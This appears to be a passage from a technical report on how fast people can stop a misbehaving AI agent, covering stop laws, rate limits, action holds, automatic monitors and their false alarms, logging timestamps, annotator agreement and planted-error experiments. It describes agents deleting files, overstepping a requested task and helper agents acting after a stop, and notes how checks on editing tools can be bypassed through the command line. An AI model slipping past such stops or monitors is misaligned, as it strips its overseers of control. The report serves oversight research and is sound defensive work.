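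Boeing, following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and "take immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. It also assumed they would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The grade determines how strict the safety requirements are, so these optimistic assumptions about pilots lowered the requirements for the machine.

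Boeing's test pilots had tried the failure in a simulator, where engineers moved the tail surface directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn, but they did not get the other warnings a bad sensor would set off. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

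The Lion Air pilots countered more than 20 automatic nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian captain partly countered the first movement about three seconds after it ended. The crew then discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

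The pilots reacted within seconds, but each reaction stopped only one movement and left the cause in place. It was harder to work out which of several simultaneous warnings mattered and which procedure to use. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault. After several movements, the captain cut off the motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew finished the flight trimming the aircraft by hand.

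The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing, and makers of other large airliners, should consider every alert that could accompany a failure wherever they assume an immediate and correct response, and should change designs, procedures or training where needed.
- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- It should develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses and build them into its certification rules.
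- It should set standards for displays that show pilots which action comes first, and then require such displays.

Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said that what the crews experienced, with several alarms going off at once, did not match the assumptions behind the aircraft's certification, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A company that tested its stop button on users who were expecting an error, with nothing else on the screen, would repeat the mistake in Boeing's simulator tests.

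### Stop requirements in AI law

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires a stop function that lets a high-risk system "come to a halt in a safe state". It does not specify how quickly the person must notice a problem or how quickly the system must halt.

Perez also mentions the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, and a Korean law on information services that refers to an "emergency shutdown". A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". None of the seven binding sets of requirements Perez found fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. His summary mentions no deadline either, though the requirements themselves may include one.

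The US government did set a deadline in one case. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. After training a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that had prompted the order, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The deadline was for obeying an order under export-control powers, so we can infer little from it about how fast somebody must stop an agent that is making a mistake.

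A single number for every system under the AI Act would be hard to justify, because the Act covers systems as different as recruitment software and medical devices. The regulations on lane keeping and trading can set one because each covers one kind of machine. Lawmakers could instead borrow the nuclear approach and require companies to show that the people who supervise a system have enough time to stop it. Companies would need measurements of detection time, though, and these hardly exist for agents.

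### Slowing or holding the agent's actions

An agent's designer can also change the terms of the formula N = r(D + R + S) − c + k without making people any faster. The next table applies five measures, one at a time, to the user who checks on the agent exactly every five minutes. Without any of these measures, the agent makes 37 calls on average between its error and the stop. The settings are invented, and each call is assumed to have one harmful effect.

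| Measure | Term it changes | Average N | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4 calls a minute | r | 12 | Steady work takes three times as long |
| Five-minute hold before each effect | c | 0.4 | Every effect comes five minutes late |
| Automatic cut-off after 10 similar effects | D and R | 10 | Large legitimate jobs stop too |
| Alert five seconds after the error | D | 8 | False alarms |
| Pause two minutes after the last look | D | 12 | The agent is idle 60% of the time |

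A rate limit on all actions is simple, but it slows good work as much as bad. Limiting only irreversible actions slows good work much less. A typical coding agent needs to take an irreversible action only about once every ten minutes, so a limit of one per minute would rarely delay it, but would allow only about 3 in the 184 seconds before a typical stop.

A limit on an agent's actions can fail if it counts calls rather than their effects. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that shell commands and other high-level actions pack many small steps into one call, so a single mistake can do more damage. A limit on calls would let through a script that sends a thousand emails. A limit on emails, set at the mail server, would catch the script and also cover emails from helper agents.

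The harness or the service has to enforce the limit, since merely asking agents to slow down had no measurable effect in Munirathinam's tests.

A hold delays the effect itself. The agent "sends" an email, for example, but the mail program keeps it for five minutes, and a stop during that time cancels it. If the hold lasts h seconds and the stop takes longer than that, the formula becomes:

N = r(D + R + S − h) + k

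If the stop arrives within the h-second hold, no effects escape. With a five-minute hold, the user who checks every five minutes stops the agent in time for 89% of errors. The remaining errors happen just after a check, and on average only a few effects escape before the stop.

Unlike an approval, a hold doesn't require a click for each wanted action, so it doesn't train people to say yes. But if nobody looks before the hold ends, the email goes out. For the user with one gap of 14 minutes, a five-minute hold is often too short. The stop also has to clear the queue. Otherwise the held emails go out after the agent has halted, and actions that the stop should have cancelled add to k.

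Some work can't wait for a hold to end. An agent clearing a full disk frees no space while the deleted files sit in a recycle folder, and an agent that needs a reply to its email loses five minutes each time. The hold also has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. The tests of Khan's separate program and of Airlock show that software can hold actions reliably, but they don't show whether a person would spot a bad action in time.

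When a single call can do the harm, a hold that delays its permanent effect is one of the few measures that help. If PocketOS's infrastructure provider had kept the deleted volume and its backups for a day, people would have had a day to respond instead of nine seconds.

### Automatic cut-offs and alerts

An automatic cut-off stops the agent without waiting for a person. The simplest kind counts actions, like the throttle on trading algorithms. A cap on all tool calls is a poor choice for agents. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a cap of 30 would interrupt about one turn in ten, while a cap of 113 would interrupt only one in a hundred but allow far more damage first. Counting one kind of effect, such as deletions outside the folder that the user named, separates errors from ordinary work better. But a count never catches a single catastrophic action, and someone who asks an agent to delete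 500 old files will have to override it.

Another kind of cut-off uses a program that watches for unusual behaviour. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends monitors that flag a problem, halt the agent or pass the decision to a person. It suggests the strongest monitoring where the stakes are high, actions are irreversible and the agent can choose its own tools. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor either overwhelms people or misses serious failures.

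In results from 2026, how well automated checks caught errors depended on how hard the errors were to recognise. Munirathinam's harness check never missed, but it only had to find a known notice, whereas Anthropic's classifier had to judge unfamiliar commands.

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful calls are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 89% of harmful calls, as Anthropic's classifier did, but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 calls, it flags about 10 harmless calls and 0.9 harmful ones, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. An agent making 12 calls a minute would trigger a false alarm about every eight minutes, slightly more often than the average EEMUA recommends for all of a plant operator's alarms. An operator with ten such agents would get a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

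If each alarm halts the agent until its user next checks on it, an average of 2.5 minutes later, the agent loses almost a quarter of its time. An alert that lets the agent continue avoids this delay, but someone then has to respond. If the user is doing something else, an alert after 5 seconds replaces the average wait of 150 seconds. The user then takes 30 seconds to find the error and 3 to respond, and the stop takes 1 second to reach the agent. The total is 39 seconds, in which the agent makes about 8 calls. If the alert misses 11% of errors, the average rises to about 11 calls.

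There is fairly good evidence that alerts help people notice failures. The programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues recognised announced failures far more readily than silent ones. Alerts fail when people don't see them, as with the emails at Knight, or don't understand them, as with the messages between OpenAI's agents.

One fault can also set off several alarms at once, as the 737 MAX shows. If a monitor alert, a failed test and a permission error appear together, the user needs to know which one to deal with first. As HPOG advises for plants, the person should quickly understand the cause and how serious it is, and know what to do next. An alert that names the suspect command and puts a stop button beside it would come close to that.

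### Pausing when nobody responds

An agent could also stop when its supervisor seems to be absent, as the lane-keeping car does. It could pause whenever five minutes pass without a look, then wait until the user has checked its work. For the user who looks in after gaps of 2, 2, 2 and 14 minutes, this would cut the average number of calls after an error from 69 to about 24, but the agent would be idle for 9 minutes in every 20.

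Pauses are less disruptive when most turns are short. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, a pause after 6.4 minutes would affect only the longest tenth of turns, even if users never checked on the agent. These turns also leave the most time for an error to go unnoticed.

It is hard to tell whether anyone is supervising. A mouse movement or a click on "continue" shows only that someone is there. The drivers who hit the obstacle on the test track had their eyes on the road. People who approve nearly every permission prompt will probably confirm their presence just as automatically. Regulation 157 requires two separate signs that the driver is available, but even those can't show that the driver understands the situation. Researchers don't seem to have tested this kind of pause on people who supervise agents.

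A pause can cause harm too. If an agent stops halfway through moving a database, customers may find some of their records in the old system and some in the new one. The car avoids an abrupt stop by continuing to drive while it warns the driver, then braking gently towards a safe place. An agent's designer would have to define a safe stopping point for each kind of job, for example by letting the agent finish or reverse the current batch of records before it halts. The batches then need to be small, because a helper agent or a long-running command keeps acting unwatched until it reaches that point.

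## Measuring the delay in real agent use

To show that people have enough time to stop its agent, a company needs to measure the delays on its own product. It can get most of them from logs that record the right events.

### What to log

Five timestamps describe the delay for one error:

- the start of the erroneous action
- the first visible sign of it on the person's screen
- the stop command, at the moment the person presses the key
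- the harness's acceptance of the stop
- the last effect

The invented log below continues the example of the agent that deletes measurement data.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Call 41 starts and deletes a measurement file (the error) |
| 0.3 | The file's name appears on the researcher's screen |
| 5.1 | Call 42 deletes a second measurement file |
| 10.0 | Call 43 deletes a third |
| 15.2 | Call 44 lists the contents of a folder |
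| 20.1 | Call 45 starts deleting a folder of 40 measurement files |
| 24.0 | The researcher presses the stop key |
| 24.6 | The harness accepts the stop, with 28 of the 40 files gone |
| 25.3 | A helper agent starts call 46 and deletes one more file |
| 26.0 | Call 45 deletes the last of its 40 files |

D + R, the time from the error to the key press, is 24.0 seconds. S, the time from the key press until the harness accepted the stop, is 0.6 seconds. N is 6 calls, including the wrong one. Five of them started before the harness accepted the stop, and the helper's call adds one to k. Counted in deleted files, N is 44, of which 13 disappeared after the harness accepted the stop.

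Recording when the first sign of an error appears on screen shows how much of the delay came from the display and how much from the person. The researcher pressed the key 23.7 seconds after the file name appeared. If the interface had shown only a summary 20 seconds after the error, the same key press would have come about 4 seconds after the first sign, and showing the error sooner would have helped more than having a more attentive user.

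All five times should come from one clock. If the interface runs on a laptop and the harness on a server, a half-second difference between their clocks could make an S of 0.2 seconds look negative.

A list of tool calls isn't enough to count an agent's effects. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) notes that a check attached to a coding agent's editing tool can miss changes the agent makes through the command line. The recorded runs from one such system contain no snapshots of the files, so nobody can find those changes afterwards. A separate program that watches the folder, database or mail server would record them. Joshi also recommends logging each side effect before it runs, so that a record remains if the command crashes halfway through.

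### Separating detection from response

The log gives D + R as a single number because it doesn't record when the researcher noticed the error. An eye tracker can show when she first looked at the file name, which is the earliest she could have noticed the error, though she may not have understood what she saw at that point.

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their programmers' gaze with smart glasses and found no reliable sign of successful checking. Across all the silent defects, participants moved their eyes to a new point less often when they fixed the defect (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other made about 7 more eye movements a minute on the task they got right. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones either.

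The other source is the participant. An experimenter can replay the screen after the stop and ask when the participant first suspected a problem. If the researcher says 20 seconds, D is 20 and R is 4, though people may misremember the moment once they know what went wrong. Participants could instead press one key when something looks odd and another to stop the agent. This gives an exact time but also reminds them to look for errors.

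N depends only on the sum of D and R, so many companies don't need to measure them separately. Separate measurements help in deciding what to fix, since a clearer display should mainly shorten D, and an easier decision or a closer button should shorten R.

### Deciding when the error began

The invented log starts with the first wrong deletion. Suppose the agent had decided in its written plan, 40 seconds earlier, that the measurement files were temporary. Measured from that decision, D + R would be 64 seconds instead of 24. Measuring from the first wrong deletion makes sense for counting harm, because no files are deleted before then, but someone who read the plan could have prevented every deletion.

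*CodeTracer* (2026) gives annotators a rule for finding the earlier point. They start from the failing test, find the step that produced the failure, and trace back through the decisions that led to it until they reach one with no earlier error behind it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators mark both the root-cause step and the first step where the failure becomes visible, which are close to the first two timestamps above. The paper reports between 89% and 99% agreement on whether each run succeeded, but this doesn't show how well people agree on the steps.

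Annotators can agree well on the step when the runs are simple. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), their agreement on the critical error had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for tasks from τ²-Bench and 0.67 for longer runs with more code. Fleiss' kappa works like Cohen's, but for more than two annotators. The annotators had to ignore errors that the agent later corrected. A study of stopping would need to count those errors, because an agent can send a wrong email before it corrects its course.

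*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for labels on 1,184 failed coding runs. But both annotators reviewed the same draft labels by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised their agreement. AI models that label runs independently can differ much more. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the same failing step in only 6 of 40 runs, and steps within three of each other in 8. Ten of the 40 were successful runs included as decoys.

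Real sessions add another difficulty because not every stop follows an error. As described earlier, some users stop web agents as a precaution. In other cases, the error is clear. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions, a user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The error began with the first of these commands. The user interrupted the agent and repeated the request word for word.

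A company should therefore write down its rule for dating errors before anyone looks at the logs, and have two people date each error independently. If they disagree, the company can calculate the delay from both starting points and publish the range.

### Agreement on when to interrupt

Agreeing on when somebody should have stepped in is even harder. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators the same instructions and the same record of a Claude agent fixing a bug in an astronomy program. They marked which of its 56 actions were points where the agent should have halted, reconsidered its approach or explained what was unclear.

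Annotators A, B and C marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, respectively. No action appeared on all three lists, and only six appeared on two.

| Pair | Actions both marked | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 1.6 | −0.18 |

For all three annotators together, Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read on the same scale as kappa, was 0.047. Modgil cites 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The annotators also disagreed about what kind of intervention the agent needed. Modgil later corrected the part of the paper about an automatic detector, but these figures did not change.

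This is a small study of one run. The agent eventually fixed the bug, so perhaps nobody needed to interrupt it. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions, then redid the work after a clearer briefing. The instructions focused mainly on an agent that was struggling, and people would presumably agree more readily about an agent that had deleted a data file.

Clear rules seem to help judges agree. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), an independent annotator and a program that applied fixed rules agreed with a kappa of 0.90 on whether to intervene across 60 runs. They chose the same type of intervention in 28 of the 30 runs where both would have stepped in. However, deciding whether to intervene is easier than deciding when. An experiment on stopping should define in advance which actions are errors, and measure delay from the error instead of from when one judge would have stopped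 the agent.

### A planted-error experiment

The simplest way to know when an error began is to plant it. *Mirror Eyes* did this by instructing the robot's language model to misread certain words, such as "white plate". It also gave every robot action the same timing, so that differences in stopping time came from the participants. For a coding agent, the harness could replay a recorded run and replace one call with a harmful one. A live agent would be more realistic, but it might correct the planted error or make others.

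Each participant would give the agent a realistic task, such as cleaning up a project folder, and could stop it at any time. The error should be equally likely at every call, so that participants can't predict when it will come. Some runs should contain no error, so that researchers can identify participants who stop every agent early, whether or not it has made a mistake.

| What varies | Settings |
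|---|---|
| Agent's speed | 2.6, 12 or 60 calls a minute |
| Watching | Continuously, between looks at another task, or over ten agents |
| Interface | Full log, commands only, summary, or an alert beside the stop button |

Testing every combination would take 36 conditions, which is too many for one study. A first experiment could test the speeds and watching conditions with the full log (nine conditions), and a second could compare the interfaces at 12 calls a minute. In every run, a program outside the harness would count the calls and effects from the planted error until all work stopped.

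**How many participants.** Suppose a new interface doubles the chance, at any given moment, that someone who hasn't yet stopped the agent after an error will do so. By the standard calculation, a comparison of two interfaces needs about 65 stops to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If people stop only half of the errors, that takes about 130 runs. Detecting a 1.5-fold increase would take about 190 stops, or 380 runs. The studies described earlier, of people noticing errors in agents' and robots' work, had between 12 and 36 participants.

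Measuring the longest delays also takes many runs. With 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that none has a delay above the true 95th percentile. It takes 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

**Expecting errors.** Reusing participants would save money, but people who have seen one planted error will look for the next. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study failed one of the first three tasks, suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Each person's response to their first error is therefore the best measure of how an unsuspecting user behaves, and the analysis should keep it separate from later responses. Long sessions with few errors also reduce suspicion, as does telling participants beforehand only that the study is about working with agents.

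Laboratory conditions can also make people careless. Another participant in the same study said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem worth much effort. To give participants something to lose, the experimenter could have them spend the first half-hour producing their own notes or data, then let the agent work on a copy and keep the originals safe.

**Ethics.** A study that withholds its purpose from participants needs approval from an ethics committee, and participants should be told the purpose afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. On live systems, a wrong email or deletion could also affect customers who never agreed to take part. The agent should therefore use copied files, a mail server that delivers nothing and a test account for payments, with no outside network connection.

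Tests on live systems can be acceptable. The agents in Munirathinam's server experiment only read information, so the commands they ran after the notice to stop did no damage. A company that plants errors in its own operations should allow only errors it can undo, tell staff that tests will happen without saying when, and have a second person ready to end the test. It should not use the results to judge individuals, who might respond by stopping everything the agents do.

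### Runs that nobody stops

In many runs the agent will finish before anyone stops it. If it finishes 60 seconds after the error, we know only that the person would have taken more than 60 seconds. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Leaving these runs out makes people look faster than they are, because the slowest responses are the most likely to be left out.

The Kaplan-Meier method counts each censored run until it ends. Suppose ten runs each contain one planted error. People stop six of them, after 8, 15, 20, 40, 70 and 120 seconds, and the other four end without a stop, after 30, 60, 90 and 180 seconds.

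| Seconds | What happens | Runs still going just before | Estimated share not yet stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Stop | 10 | 90% |
| 15 | Stop | 9 | 80% |
| 20 | Stop | 8 | 70% |
| 30 | Run ends | 7 | 70% |
| 40 | Stop | 6 | 58% |
| 60 | Run ends | 5 | 58% |
| 70 | Stop | 4 | 44% |
| 90 | Run ends | 3 | 44% |
| 120 | Stop | 2 | 22% |
| 180 | Run ends | 1 | 22% |

At each stop, the method multiplies the share by the fraction of remaining runs that nobody stopped at that moment. At 40 seconds, six runs were still going and a person stopped one of them, so the share falls from 70% to 70% × 5/6 = 58%. A run that ends by itself leaves the share unchanged but shrinks the group, so each later stop lowers the share by more.

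The six stopped runs have a mean delay of 45.5 seconds and a median of 30. The Kaplan-Meier median, the time at which the share of runs not yet stopped first falls below half, is 70 seconds. We can't calculate the mean for all runs without knowing how long the last run would have taken. If we count every delay longer than 180 seconds as 180, the area under the Kaplan-Meier curve up to that point gives an average of 85 seconds, nearly twice the mean of the six stopped runs.

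The same bias can appear in published figures. In *When to Intervene*, agents on desktop tasks recovered from only 55% of their errors before the record ended. Those recoveries took a median of two steps and as many as 78. The median excludes the other 45% of errors, so the typical error lasted longer than two steps.

Kaplan-Meier estimates what would happen if the runs continued, assuming that people whose runs ended early would have stopped errors at the same rate as everyone else. This assumption fails if a participant has read the finished work and accepted it, since more time wouldn't have helped. If that happened in all four unstopped runs, the true curve would level off at 40%, not 22%. The experimenter should therefore ask participants about each finished run. Runs in which the agent corrects its own error should get a separate category, because the person no longer has the same reason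 to stop the agent.

The number of actions, N, is known once a turn and all its background work have ended, whether or not anyone pressed stop, so it isn't censored in this way. At 12 calls a minute, the agent would make an average of about 9 calls after the error in the six stopped runs and about 13 across all ten.

These calculations require a log that shows how each run ended. Joshi's rule is to record one reason why each turn ended. He warns that some harnesses record a turn as "completed" after an error, which would make a failed run look like a normal finish.

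### Tests and drills

Developers can measure S without volunteers by having a program send the stop. The tests described earlier send stops at chosen points in a step, which is a good way to find races. To learn how long S usually lasts, the program should also send stops at random times, because people don't time their key presses to particular points in a step. Each test should cover different kinds of tools, including blocking tools, helpers and jobs on remote services.

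The test program should check from outside the harness for effects and keep watching for a fixed period after the stop, long enough to include a restart. If 300 stops in a row leave nothing running, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1% under the test conditions.

Control runs without a stop are also worth including. At first, Munirathinam identified agents that had acknowledged the notice by searching their replies for words such as "recuse", which was also part of the test account's name. The search then found an acknowledgement in a run that contained no notice, which revealed the mistake.

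Once a developer has measured human delays and delivery times, it can estimate N from ordinary logs. A program picks a random call in a recorded turn, treats it as the error, draws a human delay and a delivery time from the measurements, and counts the calls that start in that period. This method captures bursts of calls, which assuming a steady rate would hide. The human delays must be measured with agents of similar speed, because people fall further behind a faster agent.

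Operations teams can test the rest of the chain with drills. Someone plants an error in a copy of the live system at an unannounced time, and the team has to notice it, identify the agent responsible, and stop that agent. Some drills should take place at night or when the person on duty has only a phone, and the usual stop button should fail in at least one. The organiser records the five timestamps and when someone with the authority to stop the agent learns of the problem.

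D can also be easier to measure in drills than in experiments with one person, because people who notice something odd often tell their colleagues. The time of the first message asking whether anyone else has seen the problem can be used as the time of noticing, though the sender may have hesitated before writing it.

### Figures to publish

Developers should publish medians and 95th percentiles, since averages hide the slow cases. The runs to include depend on the figure.

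| Figure | Runs to include |
|---|---|
| Median and 95th percentile of D + R | Every run with an error, using Kaplan-Meier |
| Median and 95th percentile of S | Every stop, including those sent by a test program |
| Median and 95th percentile of N | Every run with an error, stopped or not |
| Share of errors never stopped | Every run with an error, with self-corrected errors listed separately |
| Share of runs stopped needlessly | Every run without an error |

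The 95th percentile of D + R doesn't exist if people leave more than 5% of errors unstopped, because no amount of time then covers 95% of them. In the ten-run example, the curve never falls below 22%, so the correct entry is "not reached within 180 seconds". If people miss more than half of the errors, as in some of the experiments described earlier, even the median doesn't exist.

Each figure should come with the number of runs, the agent's speed, and whether people were watching continuously. Interruption rates from ordinary use, like those Anthropic has published, can't replace these figures, because they count stopped turns but not the errors nobody stopped.

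Studies should also report separate figures for each type of effect, such as edits with a saved earlier version, sent messages and deletions without a backup. A combined figure would depend mostly on which errors the experimenter chose to plant. If nine in ten planted errors were harmless edits, a combined median of 5 actions could hide a median of 40 for emails. For effects that nobody can undo, the most useful figure is the share of errors where people stopped the agent before the first such effect.
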